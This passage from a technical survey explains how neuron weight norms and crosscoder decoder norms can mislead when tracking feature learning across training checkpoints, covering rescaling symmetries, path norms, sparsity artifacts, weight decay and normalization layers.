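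However, those labels come from the crosscoder, which calculates a feature's code from the activations of all the checkpoints combined. A token counts as a positive example if that code is above zero. Checkpoints with longer encoder vectors contribute more to the code, so a linear probe should recover it more easily from their activations. These checkpoints probably also have larger decoder norms, since Ge and colleagues initialized each encoder as a copy of its decoder.

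The test is therefore partly circular. It shows that decoder norms track how well a probe can recover the crosscoder's own features, but not whether they track how well a probe can decode a concept defined independently of the crosscoder. Labels from another source, such as grammatical annotations of plural nouns, could be used to test this.

Two curves can also correlate strongly just because both contain one large change. If a feature's norm jumps near step 1,000 and its probe error drops at the same time, the correlation will be close to $-1$ even if their smaller movements are unrelated. Repeating the calculation on only the checkpoints after the jump would show whether the norm also tracks gradual changes. Even then, the probes would measure only decodability, which can differ from a feature's effect on the output, as Huang and Chang found in their counting experiment.

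### Only the shape of a curve is meaningful

If one doubles a feature's code on every token and halves its decoder vector at every checkpoint, the feature contributes exactly the same vectors as before. The reconstruction error and the penalty do not change either, because both depend only on these contributions. He and colleagues conclude that the shape of a decoder-norm curve has meaning but its height does not. The following two descriptions of a feature are equivalent:

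| Code when active | Decoder norms at three checkpoints | Lengths of the contributions | Checkpoints with norm above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 3 |

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime by applying a threshold of 0.3 to the norms themselves, which gives the same feature different lifetimes in the two cases. Dividing each feature's norms by their maximum, as both groups do when plotting them, gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 in both cases. To compare the strengths of different features, one can multiply each norm by the feature's typical code when active, which gives the typical length of its contribution.

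Even the shape of a feature's curve depends on how the activations are scaled. Ge and colleagues rescale them to have the same average length at every checkpoint, so a decoder norm measures a feature's size relative to that average. If a feature always contributes a vector of length 1 while the average activation length grows from 10 to 20, its decoder norm falls by half.

This rescaling changed the curves for a version of GPT-2, which adds a vector to each token to encode its position in the text. Early in training, these position vectors were longer than the token vectors and made up so much of the activations that the initialization features started with reduced norms and peaked later. Recording the scaling factor for each checkpoint lets researchers undo the rescaling and plot the absolute norms.

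### A dictionary of output weights

He et al. fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They studied the readout, or unembedding, matrix, whose norms Liu et al. also measured. It has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the model's final hidden state. Each row is therefore the incoming weight vector of an output unit. One could plot the row's norm as for any other neuron, but that norm would combine all the features in the row.

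In this dictionary, each token has a code for each feature, and each feature has one decoder vector per checkpoint. A feature therefore corresponds to a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. For a given hidden state, the decoder norm determines how far the feature moves those tokens' scores. The method needs only the saved weights and doesn't run any text through the model. He et al. applied it to three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training data, using 32 checkpoints from each model. The dictionaries explained 81 to 92% of the variation in the rows.

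To find when the readout changed most, He and colleagues combined six measures, including changes in decoder norms, rotation of the decoder vectors, and changes in which features had the largest norms. In all three Pythia models, the combined score was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. To see how often the measures would overlap this strongly by chance, they shifted each one in time independently. Such strong overlap was rare for the two smaller models ($p=0.005$) and less rare for the largest ($p=0.04$). In OLMo-2-7B, the score was highest between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this could easily have been chance ($p=0.12$).

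At most 2% of features in the Pythia models had their largest norm in this window. Many had peaked between steps 16 and 128 and declined during the window. In the smallest Pythia model, features that peaked by step 128 averaged at least 98% of their maximum norm at step 256, but only 29% by step 3,000. In Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, they kept 63%. When a feature peaks can therefore be a poor guide to when it changes most.

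He and colleagues also studied the readout without the dictionary or its codes, which avoids the circularity of labels taken from a crosscoder. They trained probes to recognise 35 word categories, such as animal nouns, directly from the readout's rows in the smallest Pythia model. Median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) before pretraining to 87% at the end. For 33 of the categories, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000, just before or during the window. This suggests that the readout was gaining information about word meanings while its structure changed, but it does not connect any individual feature's norm to a category.

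The timing of a norm's peak also depends on the optimizer. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights and on the same data, changing only the readout's learning rate. The median feature's norm peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The models' final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats per token, so an earlier peak did not lead to a noticeably better model.

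The evidence for this effect is limited to one run per learning rate. The step count also doubled from each of these checkpoints to the next, so each shift was the smallest detectable. But the peak moved in the same direction both times, and refitting the dictionary with different random seeds gave the same result.

### When the dictionary creates the rise or fall

He and colleagues found that 24% of the features in their main dictionary for Pythia-1B were early-decaying, meaning that their norms were large near the start of training and much smaller later. When they then fitted another dictionary to the same model, using 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards, only 0.02% of its features were early-decaying.

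When He and colleagues took the curves from the first dictionary and removed everything before step 256, 25% of them still counted as early-decaying, so the missing start of each curve in the second dictionary does not by itself explain the difference between the two. The model's later weights were identical in both cases, so including the earliest checkpoints had changed the later parts of the curves. This may be because the readout barely changes over the first nine checkpoints, up to step 128, so its random starting weights count about nine times in the fit. That would favor a dictionary with features devoted to them.

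The strength of the sparsity penalty also has a large effect. The following results are for three dictionaries with 8,192 features each, all fitted to the smallest Pythia model:

| Sparsity weight $\lambda$ | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43.2% | 1.2% | 55.0% |
| 1.0 | 27.8% | 43.4% | 28.3% |
| 1.8 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 10.0% |

The share of features that appear to persist throughout training rises from almost none with a weak penalty to most with a strong one, so He and colleagues avoid drawing conclusions from the exact shares. The window of greatest change is much more reliable, since it was steps 512 to 1,600 in 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries.

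A stronger penalty made features look more persistent, which is surprising because removing weak contributions should have the opposite effect. The gates may be responsible. A stronger penalty probably closes more of them, and a feature whose gate is closed can keep its norm while contributing nothing. He and colleagues recommend checking how often a feature is active as well as its norm.

Penalties can also make a shared feature look absent from one checkpoint. Suppose a feature's code is 1 whenever it is active, and $\lambda=0.4$. By the earlier formula, the L1 penalty reduces each decoder norm by 0.2, stopping at 0. If the feature's true contributions at two checkpoints have lengths of 1.0 and 0.15, its norms will be 0.8 and 0. The feature seems to be missing from the second checkpoint, although it is present there at 15% of its strength in the first. Penalising $\tanh(z)$ instead would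 still reduce the weak contribution's norm to 0, but a contribution of length 3 would lose only about 0.002.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* when comparing a pretrained model with a version trained as a chat assistant. A concept present in both models could wrongly appear to exist in only one. The same error in a comparison of checkpoints would make a feature seem to emerge later than it did, or to disappear while the model still represented it weakly.

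The reconstruction error at each checkpoint can help detect a false zero. One can use the feature's code to predict the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If the feature is absent, the best prediction is close to zero. In the example above, the best prediction is a vector of length 0.15, because the activation still contains the contribution missing from the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues' latent scaling check works on a similar principle.

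The total reconstruction error is not sensitive enough for this purpose. Bhatia and colleagues, who used crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods of text instead of checkpoints, measured how much of the variation in new activations their reconstruction left unexplained. This is a useful check on the dictionary as a whole. But if a feature is active on 1% of tokens and its contribution is a tenth as long as the typical activation, it accounts for only about 0.01% of the activations' total squared length. The dictionary could lose that feature entirely without a visible change in the total error.

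Bhatia and colleagues' crosscoder also avoids the penalty. It keeps only the largest codes, sets the others to zero, and learns from the reconstruction error alone, which removes the fixed deduction from each decoder norm. A small code can still be set to zero, but all the languages or periods share that code, so this removes the feature's contribution from all of them and does not make the feature look specific to one.

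A crosscoder can also divide one concept between several features, each covering a different part of training. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text. Each appeared abruptly and later vanished, and their lifetimes did not overlap. Someone following only one of them would conclude that the model had stopped representing the concept, even though another feature had replaced the first.

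The sparsity penalty does not prevent such a split. Two features with identical codes, each with a norm of 1 at a different checkpoint, incur the same penalty as a single feature with a norm of 1 at both. The main drawback of the split is that it uses up space in the dictionary, which matters less when the dictionary is larger. Ge and colleagues found more splitting in larger dictionaries, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 still had exactly one feature for the concept. They found the related features by searching for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Plotting the norms of all these features together would show whether the concept had really disappeared.

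Ge and colleagues describe these splits as rare and found them mainly among features that activate very often. The three features also activated on slightly different text, so the handover may partly reflect a real change in how the model represented repetition.

### Comparing a feature's norm with its effect

For small changes, the effect of feature $i$ on some measure of the model's output is roughly

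$$f_i(x)\,\|d_i^t\|\,\|g^t(x)\|\cos\phi$$

Here $g^t$ is the gradient of that measure with respect to the activation, and $\phi$ is the angle between the gradient and the decoder vector. The decoder norm is therefore only one factor in the effect. To this approximation, a feature with a large norm has no effect if its decoder vector is perpendicular to the gradient. A feature's effect can also change while its norm stays constant, because training is still changing how the later layers use it.

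He and colleagues found a clear example of this delay in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe on the final hidden state could tell whether a sentence had a singular or plural subject with nearly perfect accuracy, but the model was still choosing between "is" and "are" at chance. The readout had not yet learned to turn the information into the correct answer. In the 31-million-parameter models, tested on a simpler prediction task, a higher learning rate for the readout closed this kind of gap sooner.

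They also used hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B and the dictionary's reconstruction of the final readout to identify the eight features that most helped to choose the correct verb. Removing these features reduced accuracy from 90% to 49%, while removing random features with similar decoder norms and activation frequencies left it at 93%. Decoder norm alone could not have distinguished the features that mattered for this task from the random ones.

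Bayazit and colleagues tested whether changes in a feature's norm at least predict changes in its effect. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three families of language models. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

$$\frac{\|d_i^2\|}{\|d_i^1\|+\|d_i^2\|}$$

This ratio is 0 if the feature exists only at the first checkpoint, 1 if it exists only at the second, and 0.5 if the norms are equal. Rescaling the code doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

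Their alternative, RelIE, replaces each norm with the absolute size of the feature's effect on a task. The effect is the change in the model's preference for a correct word over an incorrect one when the feature's code is set to zero. For example, after "The granddaughters of every customer", the correct word is "don't" and the incorrect one is "doesn't". Removing thousands of features one by one would take too long, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients.

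They then removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and measured how much more each removal affected one checkpoint than the other. In Pythia-1B, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.787 with the relative decoder norm and 0.945 with RelIE. In OLMo-1B, the correlations were 0.843 and 0.952. The norm's correlation was especially weak on sentences like the one about the granddaughters when Bayazit and colleagues compared very early Pythia checkpoints, after 128 million and 1 billion training tokens. It was only 0.316, compared with 0.934 for RelIE.

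This comparison favours RelIE, which estimates the same kind of effect that the test measures. Bayazit and colleagues also chose the ten features by their estimated effects, so the results provide little evidence about features with large norms and no effect. But the norm does fairly well for a measure that uses no information about the task. In OLMo-1B, it did slightly better than RelIE between 4 billion and 33 billion tokens (0.941 compared with 0.915).

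An effect-based curve can also show changes in a feature's role. In Pythia-1B, one feature detected the word "man". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 52% came at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Because these shares use absolute values, a feature that helped the model at one checkpoint and harmed it equally at another would have the same shares as one that helped equally at both, so it is safer to plot the signed effects as well.

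## Changes that alter norms but leave the network's function the same

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's incoming norm can therefore rise even if the network has learned nothing. Similarly, a dictionary feature's code can grow while its decoder vector shrinks, with no change in what the feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature can also be split across several neurons, which makes each neuron's norm smaller without weakening the feature.

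### Rescaling one neuron

For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{relu}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$. One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$, divide its outgoing weights by $c$, and get the same output:

$$\frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{relu}(c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x+b)$$

A neuron with $w=(0.3,0.4)$, $b=-0.1$ and $a=2$ has an activation of 0.6 on the input $(1,1)$, so it contributes 1.2 to the output. Rescaling with $c=10$ changes the parameters to $w=(3,4)$, $b=-1$ and $a=0.2$. The activation is now 6 and the contribution is still 1.2, but the incoming norm has grown from 0.5 to 5. The bias has to change too, because the contribution would be 1.38 if it stayed at $-0.1$.

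This change does not affect feature strength in any of the three senses. The neuron responds to the same inputs, and removing it has the same effect on the output. A linear probe works equally well on the larger activation, with a weight one tenth as large.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the same rescaling to criticise a different measure. Some researchers had proposed that networks generalise better when training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Rescaling by 10 multiplies the curvature of the loss along the outgoing weights by 100, so the minimum looks much sharper even though the network's predictions stay the same. Larger factors can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp.

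Their argument shows that sharpness alone cannot determine how well a network generalises, and the same logic applies to incoming norms. But it concerns weights that someone could construct, which training may never reach. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient is always perpendicular to the direction of pure rescaling, so a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms rise and fall together under gradient flow. In practice, the ambiguity matters when the two norms start far apart or when something other than the gradient changes them.

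### Splitting one neuron into several

The other change replaces a neuron with several copies. In *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) make copy $i$ by multiplying all of the neuron's weights by $c_i$, with the factors chosen so that their squares add up to 1. Each copy contributes $c_i^2$ times the original output, so together they reproduce the original output exactly. If four equal copies replace a balanced neuron whose incoming and outgoing norms are both 1, each copy has norms of 0.5. A norm threshold of 0.6 would include the original neuron but exclude all four copies. With 100 copies, each norm would be 0.1.

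Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for ReLU-like networks without biases, the split network computes the same function as the original throughout gradient flow, and the copies keep their proportions. Weight decay would also preserve these proportions, because it shrinks all the copies by the same factor. Two training runs could therefore have identical loss curves while every neuron's norm in one was half the corresponding norm in the other.

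Exact copies are unlikely in a randomly initialised network, but small starting weights produce something similar. In the early-alignment experiment, 50 neurons gathered around two directions. If 25 equal, balanced neurons share a direction that needs a total contribution of 1, each ends with a norm of 0.2. A wider network can split the same contribution among more neurons, giving each a smaller norm, so one should be cautious about comparing the norms of individual neurons across widths.

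*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different split, in which each copy keeps the full incoming weights and the copies divide the outgoing weight among themselves. Four equal copies of the neuron above then have incoming norms of 1 and outgoing norms of 0.25. A log of incoming norms would show four neurons as strong as the original, although each contributes a quarter as much to the network's output.

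### What survives both changes

To find a quantity that neither change affects, count the bias as one more incoming weight and write a neuron's contribution as

$$a\,\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x)=a\,\|w\|\;\mathrm{relu}(\hat w\cdot x)$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. Rescaling leaves both $\hat w$ and $a\|w\|$ unchanged. If several neurons share the same $\hat w$, their contributions add up to those of a single neuron with $a\|w\|$ equal to the sum of theirs. With several outputs, $a$ is a vector, and the group's total strength is

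$$s=\Big\|\sum_j \|w_j\|\,a_j\Big\|$$

When all the outgoing vectors point the same way, this is simply the product of the two norms, summed over the neurons. When they point in different directions, the sum of the products is too large because it ignores cancellation. The following arrangements all compute the same function:

| Arrangement | Incoming norms | Outgoing weights | Sum of products | $s$ | Sum of squared weights |
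|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balanced neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Same neuron rescaled by 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 100.01 |
| Four balanced copies | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Four copies with full incoming weights | 1 each | 0.25 each | 1 | 1 | 4.25 |
| Two copies that partly cancel | 1 each | 3 and −2 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

In practice, neurons rarely have exactly the same direction, so one has to group those with similar directions. Small differences in direction matter little on inputs that activate all the neurons in a group. For example, two neurons with products of 0.5 and directions 20 degrees apart act on these inputs like one neuron with a product of 0.985. Their biases must also match relative to their weights, or they switch on at different points.

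*Causal Mechanism Reduction*, a 2026 paper on pruning, scores each neuron by multiplying the variance of its activation over the data by its squared outgoing norm. Rescaling cannot change this score. Ranking neurons by variance alone would not work, because rescaling can put them in almost any order. Splitting a neuron still changes the score. Each of four balanced copies has a quarter of the variance and a quarter of the squared outgoing norm, so their scores add up to a quarter of the original. Taking the square root of each score before adding them fixes this.

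### Path norms for deeper networks

In a deeper network, a neuron's outgoing weights may lead to neurons that have little effect themselves. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that follows every path from the inputs to the output. It multiplies the weights along each path and combines the results:

$$\phi_q=\Big(\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{\text{weights on path}}|w|^q\Big)^{1/q}$$

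Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it by $c$ and divides the next by $c$, so the path products and the path norm stay the same. Splitting a neuron can change the path norm, depending on $q$. With one hidden layer, one output and $q=2$, each neuron's product is the L2 norm of its incoming weights times the absolute value of its outgoing weight, and the path norm is the square root of the sum of the squared products. If the layer's only neuron has a product of 1, splitting it into four balanced copies with products of 0.25 would lower the path norm from 1 to 0.5. With $q=1$, the path norm uses the sum of each neuron's absolute incoming weights instead of their L2 norm, and splitting doesn't change it.

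One can score a single neuron by adding up only the paths that pass through it. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer has incoming weights of 3 and 4. It sends weights of 2 and 100 to two neurons in the second layer, whose outgoing weights are 0.5 and 0. The product of its incoming and outgoing norms is about 500, almost entirely because of the weight of 100, which doesn't affect the output because the next weight on its path is 0. The neuron's path score with $q=1$ is $(3+4)\times(2\times0.5+100\times0)=7$. Neyshabur and colleagues describe path regularization as "less fooled by imbalance" for this reason.

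Large networks have too many paths to list. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) estimates that ResNet18, a common image network, has about $10^{53}$. For a plain feed-forward network, one can still compute the total for $q=1$ by replacing each weight with its absolute value and running the network once on an input of all ones. A neuron's activation in this run is the sum over the paths that lead into it. Multiplying this activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it gives the neuron's score.

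The absolute values discard signs, so path norms also overstate the strength of neurons whose paths cancel. Lebeurrier and colleagues use a vector called the path-lifting, which keeps each path's signed product. For the neuron in the first example, this vector is $(0.6,0.8,-0.2)$ both before and after rescaling, where the last entry is for the bias. One also has to record the sign of the outgoing weight, because $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ have the same path-lifting.

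Another problem is that the paths are not independent. If a neuron has two inputs and two outputs, any three of its four path products determine the fourth, provided none is zero. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, argue that counting all the paths can therefore distort the total. They base their norm only on a set of independent paths, and report that it explains generalisation more accurately than earlier measures.

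### When training keeps the two norms nearly equal

Small starting weights remove much of the ambiguity. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so a small initial difference becomes negligible once both norms have grown. Du and colleagues saw the same effect between whole layers when they trained a three-layer ReLU network. The layers' squared Frobenius norms began at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and ended at 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The difference between the first two hardly changed, but their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2.

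Under PyTorch's default initialization, the initial difference still matters for weak neurons, like the earlier one that started with an incoming norm of 0.58 and no outgoing weight. If that neuron grows until the product of its norms reaches 1, the norms will be nearly equal, at about 1.09 incoming and 0.92 outgoing.

Weight decay pulls the norms together even if they start far apart. For a fixed product, the sum of squares is smallest when the norms are equal, because

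$$\|w\|^2+a^2=2\|w\||a|+(\|w\|-|a|)^2$$

If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have norm ‖w‖ and its outgoing weights have norm ‖a‖, its sum of squared weights is ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² = 2‖w‖‖a‖ + (‖w‖ − ‖a‖)². Scaling the incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor preserves both the function and the product ‖w‖‖a‖, so weight decay can reduce the second term without changing the function. Neyshabur and colleagues used this to prove that, for a given function, the smallest possible sum of squared weights in a two-layer ReLU network is twice the smallest possible sum of its neurons' products.

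This pull towards balance can itself produce a misleading norm curve. Suppose a neuron already fits its only example, an input of length 1 with a target of 1, but has an incoming norm of 0.1 and an outgoing norm of 10. With a weight decay of 0.01 on both, its norms change roughly as follows:

| Time | Incoming norm | Outgoing norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
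| 300 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The incoming norm rises almost tenfold along a smooth curve that looks like learning, while the neuron's output changes by only about 1%. Logging both the incoming and outgoing norms, or their product, would make the rescaling visible.

### When the norms stay unequal

Weight decay may be too slow to balance the norms within one run. For example, Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional image network, on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1. With 100,000 training images and batches of 256, this took about 39,000 steps. With a weight decay of 0.0001, about 46% of the initial difference between the squared norms would remain at the end.

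Large steps can also create new differences. According to the same equations, the difference tends towards

$$\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}\left(\overline{\|g_{\text{in}}\|^2}-\overline{\|g_{\text{out}}\|^2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the bars denote averages over time of the squared gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights. At the settings above, the factor in front is 500, so even small differences between the gradients can keep the norms far apart. The equations closely matched the measured norms in VGG-16. With strong enough weight decay, the difference fell exponentially towards zero, but with weaker decay it changed in more complicated ways.

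Noise from random batches pushes the two norms towards a particular ratio. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a 2023 paper, shows that two single weights with a rescaling symmetry move towards equal size. For a neuron with many inputs, the ratio can be far from 1. By the earlier formula for a finite gradient step, the noise stops changing the difference between the squared norms on average when $a^2\,\mathbb E\|D\|^2=\mathbb E(w\cdot D)^2$, where $D$ now comes from a random batch. If the neuron has $n$ inputs and $D$ is equally likely to point in any direction, this requires $\|w\|=\sqrt n\,|a|$. A neuron with 100 inputs would then drift towards an incoming norm ten times its outgoing norm. Real gradient noise is not this uniform, so the ratio will vary between neurons.

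Giving the two layers different learning rates or weight decay changes the ratio of their norms in a predictable way. If the incoming weights have learning rate $\eta_1$ and the outgoing weights $\eta_2$, gradient flow conserves $\|w\|^2/\eta_1-a^2/\eta_2$. If the weights start tiny, a learning rate four times higher for the incoming weights therefore makes their norm twice as large as the outgoing one. With decay strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the penalty is smallest when $\|w\|/|a|=\sqrt{\lambda_2/\lambda_1}$. If only the incoming weights decay, their norm can keep shrinking while the outgoing norm grows to compensate. The network would then appear to be dropping a feature on a plot of incoming norms, even though it still uses that feature fully.

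Some researchers deliberately start with unequal norms. *Get rich quick*, a 2024 paper, reports that in nonlinear networks, unbalanced starting weights that make earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning and shorten the time to grokking on modular arithmetic. This may be because, in the growth equations, a neuron turns at a rate proportional to $|a|/\|w\|$. Multiplying $w$ by 10 and dividing $a$ by 10 leaves the neuron's current output the same but makes it turn 100 times more slowly. The ratio of the norms therefore helps predict how the neuron will learn.

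Rescaling neurons can therefore also improve training. Lebeurrier and colleagues rescaled networks' starting weights so that gradient descent would change the path products more directly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the rescaled networks reached the usual accuracy in two-thirds as many epochs. Another approach is to change the optimizer. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a 2025 survey, describes Path-SGD, which limits how far each step moves the path products rather than how far it moves the weights. Rescaling neurons then doesn't affect how the network's function changes during training.

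### Which activation functions allow rescaling

Rescaling leaves the function exactly unchanged for ReLU, leaky ReLU and linear neurons. For squared ReLU, doubling the incoming weights quadruples the activation, so the outgoing weights must be divided by four. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, gives the general rule. If multiplying the input by $c$ multiplies the activation by $c^p$, the outgoing weights must be divided by $c^p$. The quantity to log is then $\|w\|^p\|a\|$. Weight decay favours $\|w\|=\sqrt p\,\|a\|$, which for squared ReLU means an incoming norm about 1.41 times the outgoing norm. Kumar and Haupt describe the same ratio emerging early in training from very small weights.

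Rescaling the weights of a neuron with GELU, the activation function in many language models, preserves the neuron's function only approximately. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing ones by $c$ changes $z\,\Phi(z)$ to $z\,\Phi(cz)$. At $z=3$, a tenfold rescaling changes the result by about 0.1%, from 2.996 to 3.000. At $z=1$, it raises the result from 0.84 to 1.00. Large incoming weights make the neuron behave like a ReLU, and very small ones make it almost linear, so a GELU neuron's incoming norm affects what it computes.

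Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply two functions of the input:

$$a\,g(u\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)$$

The function $g$ acts as a gate, and $v\cdot x$ is the linear branch. Whatever the gate, one can multiply $v$ by $c$ and divide $a$ by $c$ without changing the output. One can rescale the gate's weights $u$ exactly only if $g$ is a function such as ReLU. With a smooth gate, the length of $u$ also controls how sharply the unit switches on. It is therefore best to log $\|v\|\|a\|$ and $\|u\|$ separately, since a single norm over all the incoming weights would mix the length of $v$, which $a$ can offset, with the length of $u$, which affects the unit's behaviour.

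## How normalization layers, optimizers and weight decay set norms

Without a normalization layer, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant changes the network's function unless the outgoing weights are divided by the same constant. If a normalization layer follows the neuron, the layer divides out the constant, so the outgoing weights don't need to change. These incoming weights are called scale-invariant, and the optimizer settings largely determine their norms, regardless of what the neuron has learned.

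### Why the length cancels

Batch normalization, common in convolutional image networks, rescales each neuron separately. It computes $w\cdot x_k$ for every example in a batch, subtracts the mean $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat z_k=\frac{w\cdot x_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Doubling $w$ doubles both the numerator and $\sigma$, so the weights $(3,4)$ and $(0.3,0.4)$ give the same $\hat z_k$. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which rarely matters.) The loss therefore satisfies $L(cw)=L(w)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

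$$w\cdot\nabla L(w)=0$$

so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector. Differentiating with respect to $w$ instead gives $\nabla L(cw)=\nabla L(w)/c$, so a vector twice as long receives a gradient half as large.

A plain gradient step subtracts $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ the gradient. The step is at right angles to $w$, so by Pythagoras' theorem

$$\|w-\eta g\|^2=\|w\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

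Without weight decay, every step makes the weight vector longer. Starting from a norm of 1, a hundred steps of length 0.1 bring it to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, whether they move the neuron towards a useful feature or back and forth between two directions. The norm therefore reflects how much the optimizer has moved the weights, including movement caused by noise from random batches. Under gradient flow, the steps are infinitely small and the norm never changes, so the earlier growth law, which tied growth to a neuron's usefulness, gives a growth rate of zero here.

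As a neuron's weight vector grows, each step turns it through a smaller angle. *MuonGS* (2026) credits van Laarhoven (2017) with deriving the resulting "effective learning rate", which is proportional to $\eta/\|w\|^2$ for plain gradient descent and $\eta/\|w\|$ for Adam. Under plain gradient descent, a neuron whose norm has tripled turns nine times more slowly.

With normalization, the neuron's strength depends on other parameters. After normalizing, the layer multiplies $\hat z$ by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias. If training drives both to zero, the neuron outputs zero, however long its weight vector is. When a ReLU follows, $|\gamma|$ times the outgoing norm replaces the product of norms from the previous section.

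### Which transformer weights are scale-invariant

Transformers usually use layer normalization or RMSNorm, which rescale each token's whole activation vector. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) point out in *Rotational Equilibrium* that layer normalization applied to a layer's output makes only the layer as a whole scale-invariant. One neuron can still increase its share of the output by growing relative to the others, so its norm divided by the layer's norm is still somewhat meaningful.

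Most current language models apply normalization before each attention or feed-forward block. Doubling a feed-forward neuron's incoming weights therefore doubles the input to its activation function, and nothing cancels the change. The block's output is added to the residual stream, a running total that the next normalization layer rescales. Doubling one block's output weights changes that block's share of the total. Normalization would cancel the doubling only if everything else added to the stream doubled too.

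| Weights | Does their length cancel? | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron followed by batch normalization | Yes, for each neuron | Gain and outgoing norm |
| Layer followed by layer normalization | Only for the whole layer | Each norm relative to the layer's, and the gain |
| Query and key matrices, if the model normalizes queries and keys | Yes, for each attention head | Gain |
| Feed-forward neuron after a normalization layer | No | Incoming and outgoing norms, including the gain |
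| Readout | No | Row norms, including the final gain |

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, describe many weight matrices in modern language models as only approximately scale-invariant. They also show how a gain can hide scale when the matrix comes after the normalization layer. The block computes

$$W(\gamma\odot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$$

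where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying $W$ by $c$ and dividing $\gamma$ by $c$ leaves the result unchanged, so every neuron in the layer can appear to grow while the gain shrinks.

The remedy is to multiply the gain into the weights before taking the norm. A neuron with weights $(3,4)$ has a norm of 5, but if the gain is $(0.1,2)$, its effective weights are $(0.3,8)$ and its effective norm is 8.0. Its direction also changes, from a mixture of both inputs to almost entirely the second.

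### The equilibrium norm

Weight decay opposes the norm growth caused by gradient steps. In grokking networks, it let useful neurons outlast competing neurons, but it affects scale-invariant neurons very differently. Kosson and colleagues studied the case where random batch noise dominates the gradients, so the weights follow a random walk.

AdamW is the version of Adam most often used for language models. It divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, then separately shrinks the weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$. For a neuron with $n$ weights, each gradient therefore adds a movement with a squared length of about $\eta^2n$, spread over several steps by momentum. If these movements are perpendicular to the weights on average, then

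$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2\approx(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2+\eta^2n$$

The norm stops changing when growth equals shrinkage. For small $\eta\lambda$, this means $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2=\eta^2n$, or

$$\|w\|=\sqrt{\frac{\eta n}{2\lambda}}$$

For a neuron with 1,000 weights, trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the equilibrium norm is $\sqrt{0.3/0.2}\approx1.22$. PyTorch's default initialization would start this neuron with a norm of about 0.58, which would roughly double even if the gradients were pure noise.

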